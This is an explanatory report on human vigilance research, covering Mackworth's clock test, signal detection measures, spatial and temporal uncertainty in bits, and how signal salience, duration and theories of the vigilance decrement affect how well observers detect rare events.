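# Signal salience, spatial uncertainty and display complexity in monitoring tasks

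## What monitoring experiments measure

A monitoring task, or vigil, is a long period of watching or listening for rare events that the observer must report. Radar operators, baggage screeners, factory inspectors and nurses who watch patients' vital signs all do this. They miss some events even when they are rested and willing, and in most studies they miss more as the watch goes on. How many they miss depends partly on how strongly the events stand out (signal salience), how well the observer can predict when and where they will come (temporal and spatial uncertainty), and how many places the observer has to watch at once (source complexity). Psychologists have run experiments on these display conditions since the 1940s. Some results concern how many events people miss over a whole watch and others how quickly people get worse, and readers of the literature often confuse the two.

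### Radar watch and the clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, searching their radar scopes for the small blips of German submarines. The operators were thoroughly trained and had every reason to do well, but they missed more blips the longer they were on watch, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter in the book *Workload Transition*. Radar crews in air defence had similar trouble. Adams (1963), in *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance*, recounts that investigators there suspected the crews only after checking the equipment and finding nothing wrong with it.

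The Royal Air Force turned to the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025), partly to learn how long a shift should last. Mackworth built the Clock Test, a laboratory stand-in for the radar scope. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step each second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to report the jump. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* gives the frequency as 12 jumps in 20 minutes, while Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour. Even at the higher rate, only one step in a hundred had to be reported.

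When observers watched for two hours without a pause, their detections fell by about 10 percent after the first half-hour and then declined more slowly. Other observers worked for half an hour, rested for half an hour and went back to the clock, and the rest fully restored their performance. In another version, a telephone message an hour into the watch encouraged observers to try harder, and their detections rose sharply. The encouragement itself may have contributed little to this rise. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, group the telephone call with the rest break as helpful interruptions, and note that urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

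Ten percent has held up as a typical loss, though the wartime story might suggest a larger one. *Predicting Human Performance III* (Teichner, 1972) pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals and found an average loss of about 10 percentage points, half of it within the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. Losses varied widely around that average. Teichner left one task, watching a continuously sweeping clock hand for brief pauses, out of the pooled curves because its losses were usually far larger.

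### Signals, neutral events and detection time

Each step of Mackworth's pointer is an event. The double steps are critical signals, the events that the observer must report. The ordinary steps are neutral events, which need no response, but the observer still has to inspect each one because it could be a signal. The event rate includes both kinds, so in the Clock Test it is 60 per minute. The signal rate is 0.6 per minute, according to Shalev's figure.

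Authors have not always distinguished the two rates. Teichner found it very hard to tell from published papers what signal rate, event rate or signal probability the experimenters had used. For some displays there is no clear answer. If a clock hand sweeps continuously and the signal is a short pause, there are no separate neutral events to count, so the probability of a signal depends on how finely one divides the time.

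The vigilance decrement is the fall in detections, or the rise in detection time, as a vigil goes on. Which measure an experimenter can use depends on how long the signal lasts. A transient signal, such as a double step, is over at once and can be missed, so the natural measure is the percentage detected. Nearly all observers eventually notice a persistent signal, such as a warning that stays on the screen. Adams ran three-hour watches over a simulated air-defence display in which a letter G beside an aircraft symbol occasionally changed to F for 20 seconds. Observers found virtually all of the changes under every condition, so the percentage detected could not distinguish the conditions. Adams therefore measured detection latency, the time from the start of the signal to the observer's report, in this case the first press of a button. Latency increased over the three hours.

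Researchers have disagreed about whether longer latencies and missed signals reflect the same underlying decline. An early review cited by Klein and Feltmate concluded that they do. Teichner disagreed and left latency out of the pooled analysis, arguing that it implied a different task or process. For practical purposes, it is safer to keep the two measures separate, because a report that comes five seconds late may not matter in one system but matter a great deal in another.

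### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

The percentage detected has a weakness of its own: observers can raise it simply by reporting more often. Someone who reported every step of the clock would catch every signal. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions made on uncertain evidence, deals with this by counting two things. A hit is a report when a signal has occurred, and a false alarm is a report when only a neutral event has. (The remaining outcomes are misses and correct rejections, and they add no information once the first two rates are known.)

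The theory supposes that each event gives the observer some amount of evidence that it was a signal. Signals give more evidence on average, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap. The observer reports whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average evidence from signals and the average from neutral events, in units of standard deviation. The criterion is the cut-off itself, or how much evidence the observer wants before reporting. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

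d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left. A d' of zero means the observer cannot tell signals from neutral events. A positive c means the observer tends not to report signals. Suppose an observer catches 95% of signals and raises false alarms on 1% of neutral events. Then z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.01) is −2.33, so d' is about 4.0 and c is 0.34.

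Now let the same observer's hit rate drop to 85% an hour later. The drop alone does not reveal what has changed. Two quite different stories fit it:

| | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 95% | 1% | 4.0 | 0.34 |
| Later, if the observer has become more cautious | 85% | 0.17% | 4.0 | 0.95 |
| Later, if the observer has become less sensitive | 85% | 4.3% | 2.8 | 0.34 |

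Only false alarms distinguish greater caution from a loss of sensitivity. They decrease when an observer becomes more cautious and increase when sensitivity falls but the response criterion, c, stays the same. A cautious observer might respond to different instructions or a different penalty for false alarms, whereas a less sensitive one probably needs a better display or a rest.

False alarms are often too rare to show whether observers have become more cautious or less sensitive. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that if observers make almost no false alarms at the start of a watch, the rate can barely fall, so the two changes look the same. A false-alarm rate of zero also leaves d' without a finite value, since z(0) is minus infinity. Researchers usually replace the zero with 0.5/n, where n is the number of neutral events, a correction Stanislaw and Todorov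 describe. With 95% hits and no false alarms, this gives a d' of about 4.5 for 200 neutral events and about 5.1 for 2,000. The difference comes entirely from the number of neutral events. The formula for d' also assumes that the evidence from signals and the evidence from neutral events follow bell curves of equal width, which researchers cannot check when observers only report a signal or stay silent.

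Teichner thought these problems serious enough to reject signal detection theory for vigilance data altogether. Skinner and Giesbrecht instead want tasks that provoke more false alarms. Klein and Feltmate add that hits and false alarms both stop during a lapse, when the observer is not taking in the display at all, so a run of lapses can look like a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity. A falling hit rate is therefore poor evidence of why people are missing more signals.

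### Uncertainty in bits

Experimenters can compare degrees of unpredictability in bits, a unit from information theory. If a signal is equally likely to appear in any of n places, the uncertainty about its location is log₂ n bits. With eight places, the uncertainty is 3 bits, because three yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities are enough to find the right place. With a single known place, it is 0 bits. Doubling the number of places always adds one bit, so going from 2 places to 4 adds as much uncertainty as going from 16 to 32.

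Uncertainty is lower when signals are more likely to appear in some places than in others. In general, uncertainty in bits is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all places, where p is the probability that a signal appears in a given place. If one of the eight places receives half of all signals and the other seven share the rest equally, the uncertainty is about 2.4 bits, compared with 3 bits when all eight are equally likely.

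Temporal uncertainty can be calculated in the same way, but the result depends on how time is divided. A signal that is equally likely to occur in any one of eight minutes has 3 bits of temporal uncertainty, but dividing the same eight minutes into half-minutes gives 4 bits. Figures for temporal uncertainty are therefore comparable only between experiments that divide time into intervals of the same length.

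Spatial uncertainty, measured in bits, is distinct from the number of sources, which are the places an observer must check for signals, such as dials or panels. A small screen on which a blip can appear at any of eight points may have 3 bits of spatial uncertainty, the same as a wall of eight dials. But an observer might need only one glance to check the screen and eight to check the dials.

### Overall level and decrement

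Consider two invented two-hour watches, with the percentage of signals detected in each half-hour:

| | 0–30 min | 30–60 min | 60–90 min | 90–120 min | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch A | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Watch B | 95 | 85 | 80 | 76 | 84 |

Watch A has a low overall detection rate and no vigilance decrement, while watch B has a high overall rate and a decrement of 19 points. Even at its lowest, the detection rate in B is higher than in A at any time, though a researcher interested in the decline would consider B the problem.

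Nearly every claim about faint signals, uncertain locations or extra displays depends on whether the condition lowers the overall level of detection or steepens the decrement, the decline in detection over the watch. A condition that lowers the overall level reduces detections from the first minute, and neither shorter shifts nor rest breaks will restore them. A condition that steepens the decrement may do no harm in a ten-minute watch but a lot in a two-hour one, and in that case breaks can help, as they did for Mackworth's observers. An experimenter can show an effect on level with a gap between two detection curves, but showing an effect on the decrement takes more data because the gap has to widen with time.

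Averaging can make a decline in detection look like a low, steady level. Suppose detection starts at 95%, falls steadily to 60% over the first ten minutes and then stays there. An experimenter who averages each half-hour will report roughly 66%, 60%, 60% and 60%, a nearly flat curve that hides most of the 35-point drop. Teichner criticized this practice because averages over 10 to 30 minutes tend to hide the part of the curve that changes fastest. Measuring how well people detect the signal before the vigil begins would solve the problem, but few of the 37 studies he examined had done so acceptably. When Teichner plotted all their results against time on watch, the points looked randomly scattered. A common decline appeared only after he sorted the studies by their best score in the first half-hour, which he used as a rough substitute for the missing starting level.

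Declines in hit rate that begin at different levels are hard to compare, because equal changes in percentage can reflect different changes in sensitivity. If false alarms stay constant, a fall from 95% to 85% lowers d' by about 0.6. The same loss of d' would bring an observer who started at 60% down to about 36%. A claim that one condition speeds the decline more than another can therefore be true when the decline is measured in percentages but false when it is measured in d', or the reverse.

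### A list of the factors

*Vigilance and Target Detection* sets out the conditions that affect monitoring in a single equation:

P = f(M, S, U, B, C)

Performance (P) is a function of signal modality (M), meaning whether people see, hear or feel the signals; signal salience (S); uncertainty about when or where signals will occur (U); the background of neutral events (B); and task complexity (C). The chapter traces the equation to Jerison, whose *Experiments on Vigilance* (1959) includes a report on an empirical model of vigilance, and to a 1985 revision by Warm and Berch.

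Despite its form, the equation is a list of factors. The function f has no specified shape and the letters have no common units, so the equation can't be used to calculate a detection rate from five values. P may stand for the overall level or for the decrement, and a factor can change one without changing the other. The factors also interact. For instance, the effect of a signal's strength depends on the event rate. C is the least precisely defined term, since researchers have used "complexity" for both the number of sources and the difficulty of the judgement each event requires.

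The rest of this report covers the effects of salience, uncertainty and source complexity. It discusses modality and background events where they alter those effects, as the rate of background events often does. Observers generally detect fewer signals, and detect them more slowly, when neutral background events occur 30 times a minute rather than 5, and their performance also tends to decline more steeply during the watch.

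## How faint and brief signals affect detection

Salience is how strongly a critical signal stands out from the neutral events around it. The same flash is therefore less salient among flashes that are nearly as bright than among dim ones. Some experimenters use the term "task difficulty" instead. Davies, Lang and Shackleton (1973), for instance, defined it as the brightness difference between signals and non-signals.

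A signal can stand out because it is strong against the background, as a tone can be against hiss, because it involves a large change, or because it lasts longer. Warm, Wait and Loeb (1976) varied the size of the change in *Head restraint enhances visual monitoring performance*. A bar of light normally moved 24 mm, and the signal was a movement of 26 mm in one condition and 32 mm in another. A longer signal gives the observer more time to notice it, but duration may also be what distinguishes signals from neutral events. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, observers watched a stream of grey pictures that lasted 800 milliseconds each and reported any that lasted 1,200. Adding two seconds to every picture would give observers more time to look, but would probably make the long ones harder to pick out.

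A signal's salience is different from its importance. A submarine's echo matters a great deal to a ship's crew but may be fainter than the echo from a rock. Making a signal matter more can change how willing people are to report it without making it easier to perceive. Reece (1973), in *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*, describes an experiment by Levine in which people listened for a quiet tone in loud noise. Raising the penalties for misses and false alarms made listeners more cautious but left their sensitivity (d') unchanged. Guralnick (1972) gave some observers ten points for a hit and took away ten for a miss, while others gained or lost only one. The two groups performed almost identically. Reece suspects that the $25 prize was too remote to motivate most people, since only the best scorer over eight days would receive it.

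Rarity is also separate from salience, because a rarer signal is less expected but looks no different. In the picture task, the experimenters varied the share of long pictures (10, 15 or 20%) but kept the 400-millisecond difference in duration the same.

### The psychometric curve

A psychometric curve shows how the probability of detection rises with the strength of a signal. In *Non-independence of successive responses in measurements of the visual threshold*, Verplanck, Collier and Cotton (1952) define such curves more broadly. The curve may relate any response, such as "yes" or "greater", to the spatial, temporal or energy characteristics of a stimulus, so the horizontal axis can be brightness, length or duration.

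The curve is usually S-shaped, and signal detection theory explains why. Suppose an observer keeps a fixed cut-off that produces false alarms on 1% of neutral events, and an experimenter strengthens the signal so that d' rises in equal steps:

| d' | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1% | 9% | 37% | 75% | 95% | 99.6% |

Raising d' from 2 to 3 adds 38 percentage points to the detection rate, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds fewer than 5. A stronger signal shifts the bell curve of evidence further past the cut-off for reporting a signal, and detections rise fastest as the middle of the curve crosses that cut-off. Making a warning light slightly brighter may therefore improve detection a lot if people catch the signal half the time, but hardly at all if they nearly always catch it or nearly always miss it.

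Reece measured three points on such a curve. People saw two horizontal lines in quick succession, one of them 3 cm long, and had to say which was longer. A computer adjusted the length of the other line until they were right 60, 75 or 90% of the time, with ten people at each level. The adjusted line averaged 3.23, 3.43 and 3.84 cm at the three levels. Going from 60 to 75% took an extra 2 mm, and going from 75 to 90% took another 4 mm. The curve is also shallower below 60%, since guessing gives 50% and the first 2.3 mm added only ten points. The slopes are rough because the three points come from different people.

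Each person then watched a series of 3 cm lines for an hour, looking for an occasional line of the length the test had set for them. The table gives results for the first 15 minutes, before time on watch could have much effect. The values of d' are calculated from each group's pooled hits and false alarms.

| Extra length of signal | Correct when comparing two lines | Hits | False alarms per person | d' |
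|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.4 mm | 90% | 85% | 7 | 3.0 |
| 4.3 mm | 75% | 72.5% | 17 | 2.2 |
| 2.3 mm | 60% | 47.5% | 27 | 1.3 |

Each hit rate is based on only 40 signals, but the pattern is clear. People who watched for smaller differences missed more signals and also raised more false alarms. Greater caution would have reduced false alarms, so salience mainly affected sensitivity. Caution did increase somewhat, with a criterion (c) of about 0.5 in the two easier groups and 0.7 in the hardest.

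The curve depends on the observer and the situation, and it can shift even when the display stays the same. In an earlier experiment, Reece's observers looked into a viewing mask and detected 70 to 80% of signals only 1 or 2 mm longer than the neutral lines. Observers in front of an open screen needed a difference of about 4 mm to detect 75%, though they were taking a different kind of test. Practice also shifts the curve. Four people who listened for tones of slightly different loudness had an average d' of 1.85 in the first 15 minutes of their first day and 3.97 in the first 15 minutes of their fifth.

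No amount of strength will get a brief signal through a lapse. If someone lapses 10% of the time, the curve for brief signals flattens out at 90%:

hit rate = (1 − lapse rate) × hit rate when attending

Researchers can use the psychometric curve to tell lapses from poor sensitivity, because lapses lower the top of the curve while poor sensitivity shifts it sideways or makes it shallower. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* used a model based on this general approach to separate lapses, sensitivity and willingness to respond in 129 online participants.

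### Experiments on signal strength

In experiments with long watches, people consistently detect more signals when the signals are stronger relative to their background. *Vigilance and Target Detection* credits this finding to Adams (1956), who used faint lights, Loeb and Binford (1963), who used sounds, and Guralnick (1972). The chapter adds that stronger signals also made performance steadier over time, but the evidence for that effect is less consistent. Helton and Warm examined it directly in 2008.

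Guralnick's experiment shows how widely salience can vary in these studies. Observers judged for an hour whether two vertical lines were the same length. In a pilot test of the easy version, participants detected over 99% of the different pairs and raised false alarms on no more than 0.2% of the others, which implies a d' above 5. (Reece gives the hit rate as both 99.15% and 99.75%, but the difference hardly matters.) Guralnick set the difficult version to a d' between 1.5 and 2.5, and observers detected about 70% of the different pairs at the start of the watch.

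Davenport (1968) found the faintest 1,000 Hz tone each listener could hear, then played tones 1, 2, 3 or 4 decibels above that threshold, at four durations, during an 80-minute session. Reece reports that detection improved the further a tone was above the listener's threshold. The tones came out of silence, with no neutral tones to reject, so listeners only had to notice a sound, whereas most monitoring tasks require people to pick out one event from many similar ones. Listeners also heard all four strengths mixed together in one session, which may have affected what they listened for.

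Warm and colleagues came closer to ordinary monitoring, and their result complicates the simple story. In their 45-minute task, 120 students watched the moving bar described above. Each event was a pair of movements, and in a signal the second movement was longer than the first by either 2 or 8 mm. Events came 6 or 21 times a minute, and there were five signals in every 15 minutes. Half of the students sat freely, while the others used a headrest with a chin support. Averaged over the whole watch, they detected these percentages of signals:

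| | 2 mm change | 8 mm change |
|---|---|---|
| Head free, 6 events per minute | 84 | 98 |
| Head free, 21 events per minute | 53 | 80 |
| Head restrained, 6 events per minute | 92 | 89 |
| Head restrained, 21 events per minute | 82 | 80 |

When people could move their heads, the larger change had a clear advantage, but this disappeared when a headrest kept their heads still. The headrest raised detection of the small change from 68 to 87%, averaged over both event rates, and did not improve detection of the large one. Warm and colleagues suggest that people who could move their heads sometimes saw the bar only in peripheral vision, where a 2 mm difference is hard to see. Head movement could also have shifted the apparent position of a white reference line that marked where an ordinary movement ended. If this explanation is right, much of the benefit of a large change is that people can still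 notice it without a good view of the bar.

Before the experiment, alert observers who had to choose between a signal and a neutral event nearly always chose correctly, even for the 2 mm change, so the signals were not too faint to see. Yet people watching freely at the fast event rate missed almost half of the same signals. A designer who tests a warning's visibility by looking straight at it could therefore overestimate how often an operator will catch it. False alarms were also more common for the small change (7.2%) than for the large one (2.9%), so caution alone again cannot explain the extra misses.

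Corcoran and colleagues (1977) had people listen to pulses of sound and abruptly made the pulses louder midway through the session. Detections rose and stayed higher for the rest of the session, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, which presents this as an effect of salience. The chapter describes the change as "turning up the gain", which suggests that neutral pulses became louder along with the signals. If so, the relative difference between them might have stayed the same, and detection could have improved because the sounds rose further above the background or because the change was sudden. A control group whose pulses became quieter just as suddenly would help to separate these explanations.

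### Experiments on duration

Longer signals are easier to detect, with diminishing returns. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that in a 1970 experiment by Warm, Loeb and Alluisi, detection of visual signals rose quickly with duration at first, then more slowly, and stopped improving at about four seconds.

Simple arithmetic produces a similar curve. Suppose an observer has the same chance p of noticing a signal in each second it is present, independently of the seconds before. The chance of noticing it within t seconds is

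1 − (1 − p)^t

If p, the chance of detecting the signal in any one second, is 0.5 (an illustrative value), the observer catches 50% of one-second signals, 75% of two-second signals and 94% of four-second signals. Doubling the duration to eight seconds adds less than 6 points. These figures assume that each second is independent, but someone who is looking away now will probably still be looking away a moment later. This makes very short extensions less useful and long ones more useful, because the signal has to outlast the interruption.

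Baker (1963), as reported by Teichner, tested much shorter signals. Observers watched a sweeping clock hand for pauses, which occurred about once every three minutes. When the pauses lasted 0.2 seconds, the best detection rate early in the watch was between 70 and 79%. For longer pauses, up to 0.8 seconds, Teichner used a starting level of 98%. Performance stayed largely steady over the watch with pauses of 0.6 and 0.8 seconds, but fell a great deal with some shorter ones.

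Baker's experiment cannot separate the effect of viewing time from the effect of the size of the change, because a longer pause gives the observer more time to notice it and also leaves the hand further behind where it should be. Teichner thought duration must also matter for stationary signals, at least within limits, but found too little evidence to say how much.

### Whether the studies fit one curve

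If strength and duration largely determine how many signals people catch, results from different laboratories should agree after accounting for those factors. Teichner's pooled analysis of 37 studies tested something close to this. He first tried to fit one curve of detection against time to all the experiments, assuming that the differences between them did not matter, but the curve did not fit. He then grouped the studies by signal duration, signal rate, signal probability and event rate. Each of these had made a difference in some experiments, but the effects were inconsistent across experiments. Grouping by the kind of signal, such as flashes of light, helped only a little.

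Teichner's only successful grouping of the studies was by each one's best early score. The groups were ten-point bands, from 30–39% up to 90–99%, and Teichner drew a line through each band by eye. The lines had broadly similar shapes but different heights, so a family of curves fitted the studies better than a single curve did.

Teichner then smoothed the curves by assuming that they differed only in their starting points. Before smoothing, the curve for the highest band dropped sharply and levelled off near 70%, while the curve for the lowest band, which started in the 30s, showed no drop. Smoothing reduced the loss in the highest band and added one to the lowest. The average loss of ten points is therefore a reasonable summary of the studies together, but weak evidence that detection declines in the same way for strong and faint signals.

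The starting level is also an imperfect measure of salience, because it reflects practice, eyesight and effort as well as the signal, and choosing the best early score favours whichever period happened to go well. Teichner avoided these problems in a 1962 experiment by first testing each person with a brief light and setting its brightness so that they would detect a chosen percentage of flashes. Detection at every point in the later watch depended on that percentage, which is good evidence that signal strength affects detection throughout. He left the study out of the pooled analysis because the decline in detection over time was unusually large, possibly because the long preliminary test had reduced people's motivation.

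Physical units are a poor way to compare salience across experiments, because a 2 mm change or a half-second flash may be obvious on one display and nearly invisible on another. A better measure would be how often a fresh, attentive observer detects the signal.

### Transient and persistent signals

Low salience makes people miss transient signals, which last only a moment, and makes them slow to report persistent ones, which stay until someone notices them or at least for many seconds.

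Take a faint signal that an observer has a 5% chance of noticing in any given second. If it lasts four seconds, the formula above gives a detection rate of 19%, and the experimenter will record a disastrous number of misses. If it stays on indefinitely, the observer will find 64% of such signals within 20 seconds and 95% within a minute. The experimenter will now record almost no misses and an average delay of 20 seconds. (The same arithmetic affects people who scan several displays, because a brief signal can come and go while they are looking elsewhere.)

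When signals persist, salience mainly affects how quickly people respond. Reece cites a study by Hawkes and Loeb (1962) in which people reacted consistently faster to more intense signals. *Methods for Mitigating the Vigilance Decrement in an Auditory Sonar Monitoring Task* (Arrabito, Abel and Lam) cites a listening experiment in which both speed and accuracy improved as signals became louder.

A signal that stays on the display is effectively transient if the deadline for reporting it is short, because later reports count as misses. Warm and colleagues accepted only responses within 2.5 seconds of a signal and counted later ones as false alarms. Adams's air-defence observers had 20 seconds to find each changed letter, but many of their reports would have been too late for a system that needed an answer in three seconds.

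A persistent but barely visible change is harder to classify. If the needle on a pressure gauge normally rests at 50 and now rests at 51, the change is highly salient by duration, since it may last all day, but hardly salient by size. If an operator has even a small chance p of noticing the difference at each glance, persistence will eventually make up for faintness by giving the operator more chances to look, though only after a long delay. But if the needle is so thick that 50 and 51 look the same, p is zero and the formula gives zero however long the signal lasts.

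The needle's movement from 50 to 51 is also a brief event, and it may draw the eye in a way the new position does not. Once the needle has stopped, the operator has to compare its position with a remembered one. A mark at 50 would remove the need for memory, much as the reference line did on Warm and colleagues' display, and is one simple way to make the change more salient. Without the mark, some operators will report the change late and others will never report it, so an experimenter needs to record both latency and misses. A single salience score for the needle would not explain either.

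### Faint and brief sounds in sonar

Sonar operators listen for signals that are often faint and brief. Passive sonar picks up noise from a vessel, while active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo, which carries only a fraction of the pulse's energy. Reflections from other objects can easily hide the echo. Arrabito and colleagues describe short sounds that may reveal a submarine, such as its hull popping as it changes depth, an engine starting, or a squeak from the rudder. An operator who misses one of these sounds may have to wait for the submarine to make another.

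Sound has an advantage here because an operator can hear a signal while looking elsewhere. But turning up the volume is not always a good way to make the signal more salient. If the background noise in the recording rises with the target, the ratio between them stays the same, and very loud sound can damage hearing or interfere with conversation. Arrabito and colleagues suggest two methods that make the target stand out more without making it louder. One is to reduce cabin noise at the operator's ear with ordinary hearing protection or noise-cancelling headsets. The other is to use headphones to make competing sounds seem to come from different directions.

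Operators often do not know exactly what the target will sound like, because a submarine's crew may muffle its noise and the sea distorts the rest. Arrabito and colleagues cite an experiment by Childs (1976) in which people who had not been told what to look or listen for made fewer correct responses and more false alarms. A sound that differs clearly from the background can therefore go unreported if the operator does not know which differences matter.

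Instructions also affect how many faint sounds operators report. In a simulated sonar task by Colquhoun (1967), people detected substantially more targets when told to report anything that resembled one than when told to report only if certain. The sounds were equally salient under both instructions, so a higher detection rate on a real sonar set would not by itself show that its targets had become easier to hear. Arrabito and colleagues note that no data are available on how well working sonar operators detect targets, and that navies often classify recordings of the sounds. The methods they recommend for making targets stand out come from laboratory research, and nobody had evaluated them on real sonar watches when they wrote.

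## Whether faint signals speed the decline

People detect faint signals less often overall, and many vigilance researchers think faint signals also make detection decline faster over time. Brau, Sugarman and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of image degradation and temporal dynamics on sustained attention*, describe a clear link between low salience and larger declines over time. They note that experimenters have blurred images or lowered their contrast to produce a decline in under eight minutes. If the link also holds in workplaces, people who watch for faint signals need shorter shifts as well as better displays.

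### Evidence for a steeper decline

Helton and Warm (2008), in *Signal salience and the mindlessness theory of vigilance*, randomly assigned 176 people to watch for signals of high or low salience. Salience affected both overall performance and the rate of decline. Participants' reports of thoughts unrelated to the task were associated with overall performance but not with the size of the decline, while their reports of feeling alert and energetic were associated with both. Helton and Warm concluded that watching for signals drains a limited mental resource, and that wandering thoughts do not explain the decline.

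The effect of salience is the more secure of these findings because participants were randomly assigned to the signals they watched for. Participants rated their alertness after the watch, so those who had struggled may have felt worse because of it.

Nuechterlein, Parasuraman and Jiang (1983) found a much faster loss. Their observers watched a series of digits, deliberately blurred with an out-of-focus projector lens and overlaid with visual noise, and reported each zero. Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) report in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that sensitivity (d') fell within the first five minutes of a ten-minute vigil. The blur may not fully explain the loss, however. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley, in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, cite the experiment among those that combined heavy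 mental demands with a high event rate.

Comparisons across many studies give the claim less support. See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity usually fell during a watch. But salience did not significantly predict the size of the fall, as Fraulini and colleagues acknowledge, and See and colleagues recommended more research on its effect. This is fairly weak evidence against an effect, since there is no common scale for salience across such different displays. Older experiments by Mackworth and Taylor (1963) also give the claim less support. Klein and Feltmate report that d' declined in them whether the task was fairly easy (a d' of 3.0) or hard (1.0), so a signal does not have to be very faint for sensitivity to fall.

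A better test would vary salience in small steps and follow the same people at each step. Brau and colleagues pointed out that nobody had done this with blur and contrast, and they showed 36 people city and mountain scenes at six levels of each. In the version where one scene faded into the next, each level took up only about 80 seconds of an eight-minute run. The experiment could show how much performance drops with blur, but not whether performance declines faster when people look at blurred scenes for a long time.

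### Why detection might fall

Helton and Warm's conclusion rests on resource theory, which holds that telling signals from neutral events takes mental capacity, that harder discriminations take more of it, and that people use up their limited supply during a watch faster than they can restore it. Fraulini and colleagues suggest that this resource may have a physical basis, since blood flow to the brain also falls during a watch. Another version of the theory holds that capacity stays the same, but more of it gradually goes to thoughts unrelated to the task.

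According to the mindlessness theory, people stop putting in effort and respond by routine when signals are rare and the task is repetitive. Grier, Warm and colleagues, in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness*, reasoned that a task people do mindlessly should feel easy. They had 64 students inspect pictures of electronic parts for 50 minutes. A good part was a large dot with a small dot 1 cm away on each side, and in a damaged part one of the small dots was 1.5 cm away. Parts appeared 20 times a minute for a fifth of a second each, and one in 20 was damaged.

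Half of the students had the ordinary instructions, to press a key for each damaged part. The others pressed it for every good part and did nothing for damaged ones, a routine that earlier researchers had designed to encourage mindlessness. Detections fell in both groups, but fell further among the students who pressed for damaged parts. Both groups rated the workload near the upper end of the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and far higher than other students rated sorting cards.

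These ratings make it hard to argue that the students had simply stopped trying. They are weaker evidence that a resource ran out, because a person whose attention keeps wandering and has to be brought back may also find a dull task exhausting. Only 16 students in each group rated the workload, too few to reveal a modest difference.

A third possibility is that people take in less of the display as time passes. Jerison and Pickett argued in 1963 that an observer is always deciding, in effect, whether to attend to the display at all. Observers may look away, daydream or briefly fall asleep. Buckley, Helton and colleagues (2016), in *Attention lapses and behavioural microsleeps*, define microsleeps as 0.5 to 15 seconds of unresponsiveness with drooping or closed eyes, and cite studies that found them in 53 to 80% of adults who were not short of sleep. *Mind wandering is associated with worsening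 attentional vigilance* (2024) links mind wandering to worsening performance over time, a link that Helton and Warm did not find.

Finally, observers may notice as much as before but become less willing to report it. People often begin a watch expecting too many signals, perhaps because signals were common during practice, and raise their criterion for reporting as they learn how rare signals are. Craig (1978) reanalysed 30 published studies and found that at first observers tended to report more signals than there were, then moved towards one report per signal. Fraulini and colleagues reply that Craig regarded this adjustment as a by-product of poor training, so it may have little relevance to people who know their task well.

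### What each explanation predicts

If hard discriminations use up a resource, d' should fall further in a watch for faint signals than in one for strong signals. The mindlessness theory does not predict this, because the task is about equally dull whether the signals are faint or strong. It might even predict the reverse, since people can detect an obvious signal by routine more easily than a subtle one. Helton and Warm's result therefore fits resource theory better.

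Lapses and caution are harder to rule out, because either can change the detection of strong and faint signals by different amounts. Suppose an observer has a d' of 4.0 for strong signals and 2.5 for faint ones, and uses the same cut-off for both. The table shows what happens later in the watch if only one thing changes. The loss of sensitivity is set at a fifth, roughly what Swets (1977) found in the experiments where d' fell reliably.

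| | Strong signals detected | Faint signals detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 97% | 67% | 2.0% |
| Later, if the cut-off has risen by 0.5 | 93% | 48% | 0.5% |
| Later, if d' has fallen by a fifth | 87% | 48% | 2.0% |
| Later, if the observer lapses 10% of the time | 88% | 60% | 1.8% |

Greater caution lowers this observer's detection rate by 19 points for faint signals and by fewer than 5 for strong ones, although sensitivity has not changed. Resource theory predicts a steeper fall in detections for faint signals, but the same pattern would therefore also appear if people only became more reluctant to report. Complete lapses, by contrast, remove the same fraction of detections for both kinds of signal, so the rate falls by more points for strong signals, which started higher.

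Partial inattention, by contrast, could make detection decline more steeply for faint signals than for strong ones without draining any mental resource. Someone whose gaze drifts to the edge of the display may still catch a large change but miss a small one. Warm and colleagues suspected this of observers who could move their heads.

### Ceilings, floors and lapses

A ceiling effect can exaggerate how much faster detection declines for faint signals than for strong ones, because a loss of sensitivity (d') barely lowers detection rates that start near 100%. If two groups lost the same amount of sensitivity, their detection rates could fall steeply for faint signals and hardly at all for strong ones. Comparing d' instead of detection rates would help in principle, but people who watch for obvious signals make so few errors that researchers can barely estimate their d'.

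When false alarms are rare, greater caution is hard to tell from lost sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that this undermines the evidence for lost sensitivity in modern vigilance tasks. Suppose an observer detects 95% of signals and has a true false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so that 200 neutral events usually produce no false alarms. Later the observer becomes more cautious, and detections fall to 85%. The count of false alarms stays at zero, so with the usual correction the measured d' falls from about 4.5 to 3.8, although the observer's true sensitivity has not changed.

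Thomson and colleagues tested the argument with a 12-minute online task in which people looked for the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. For one group, the stream also included "lures", the names of animals without four legs, which were as common as the targets and attracted more false alarms. When the researchers counted every response, sensitivity seemed to fall and caution to rise. When they compared only targets and lures, people still became more cautious, but their sensitivity did not fall.

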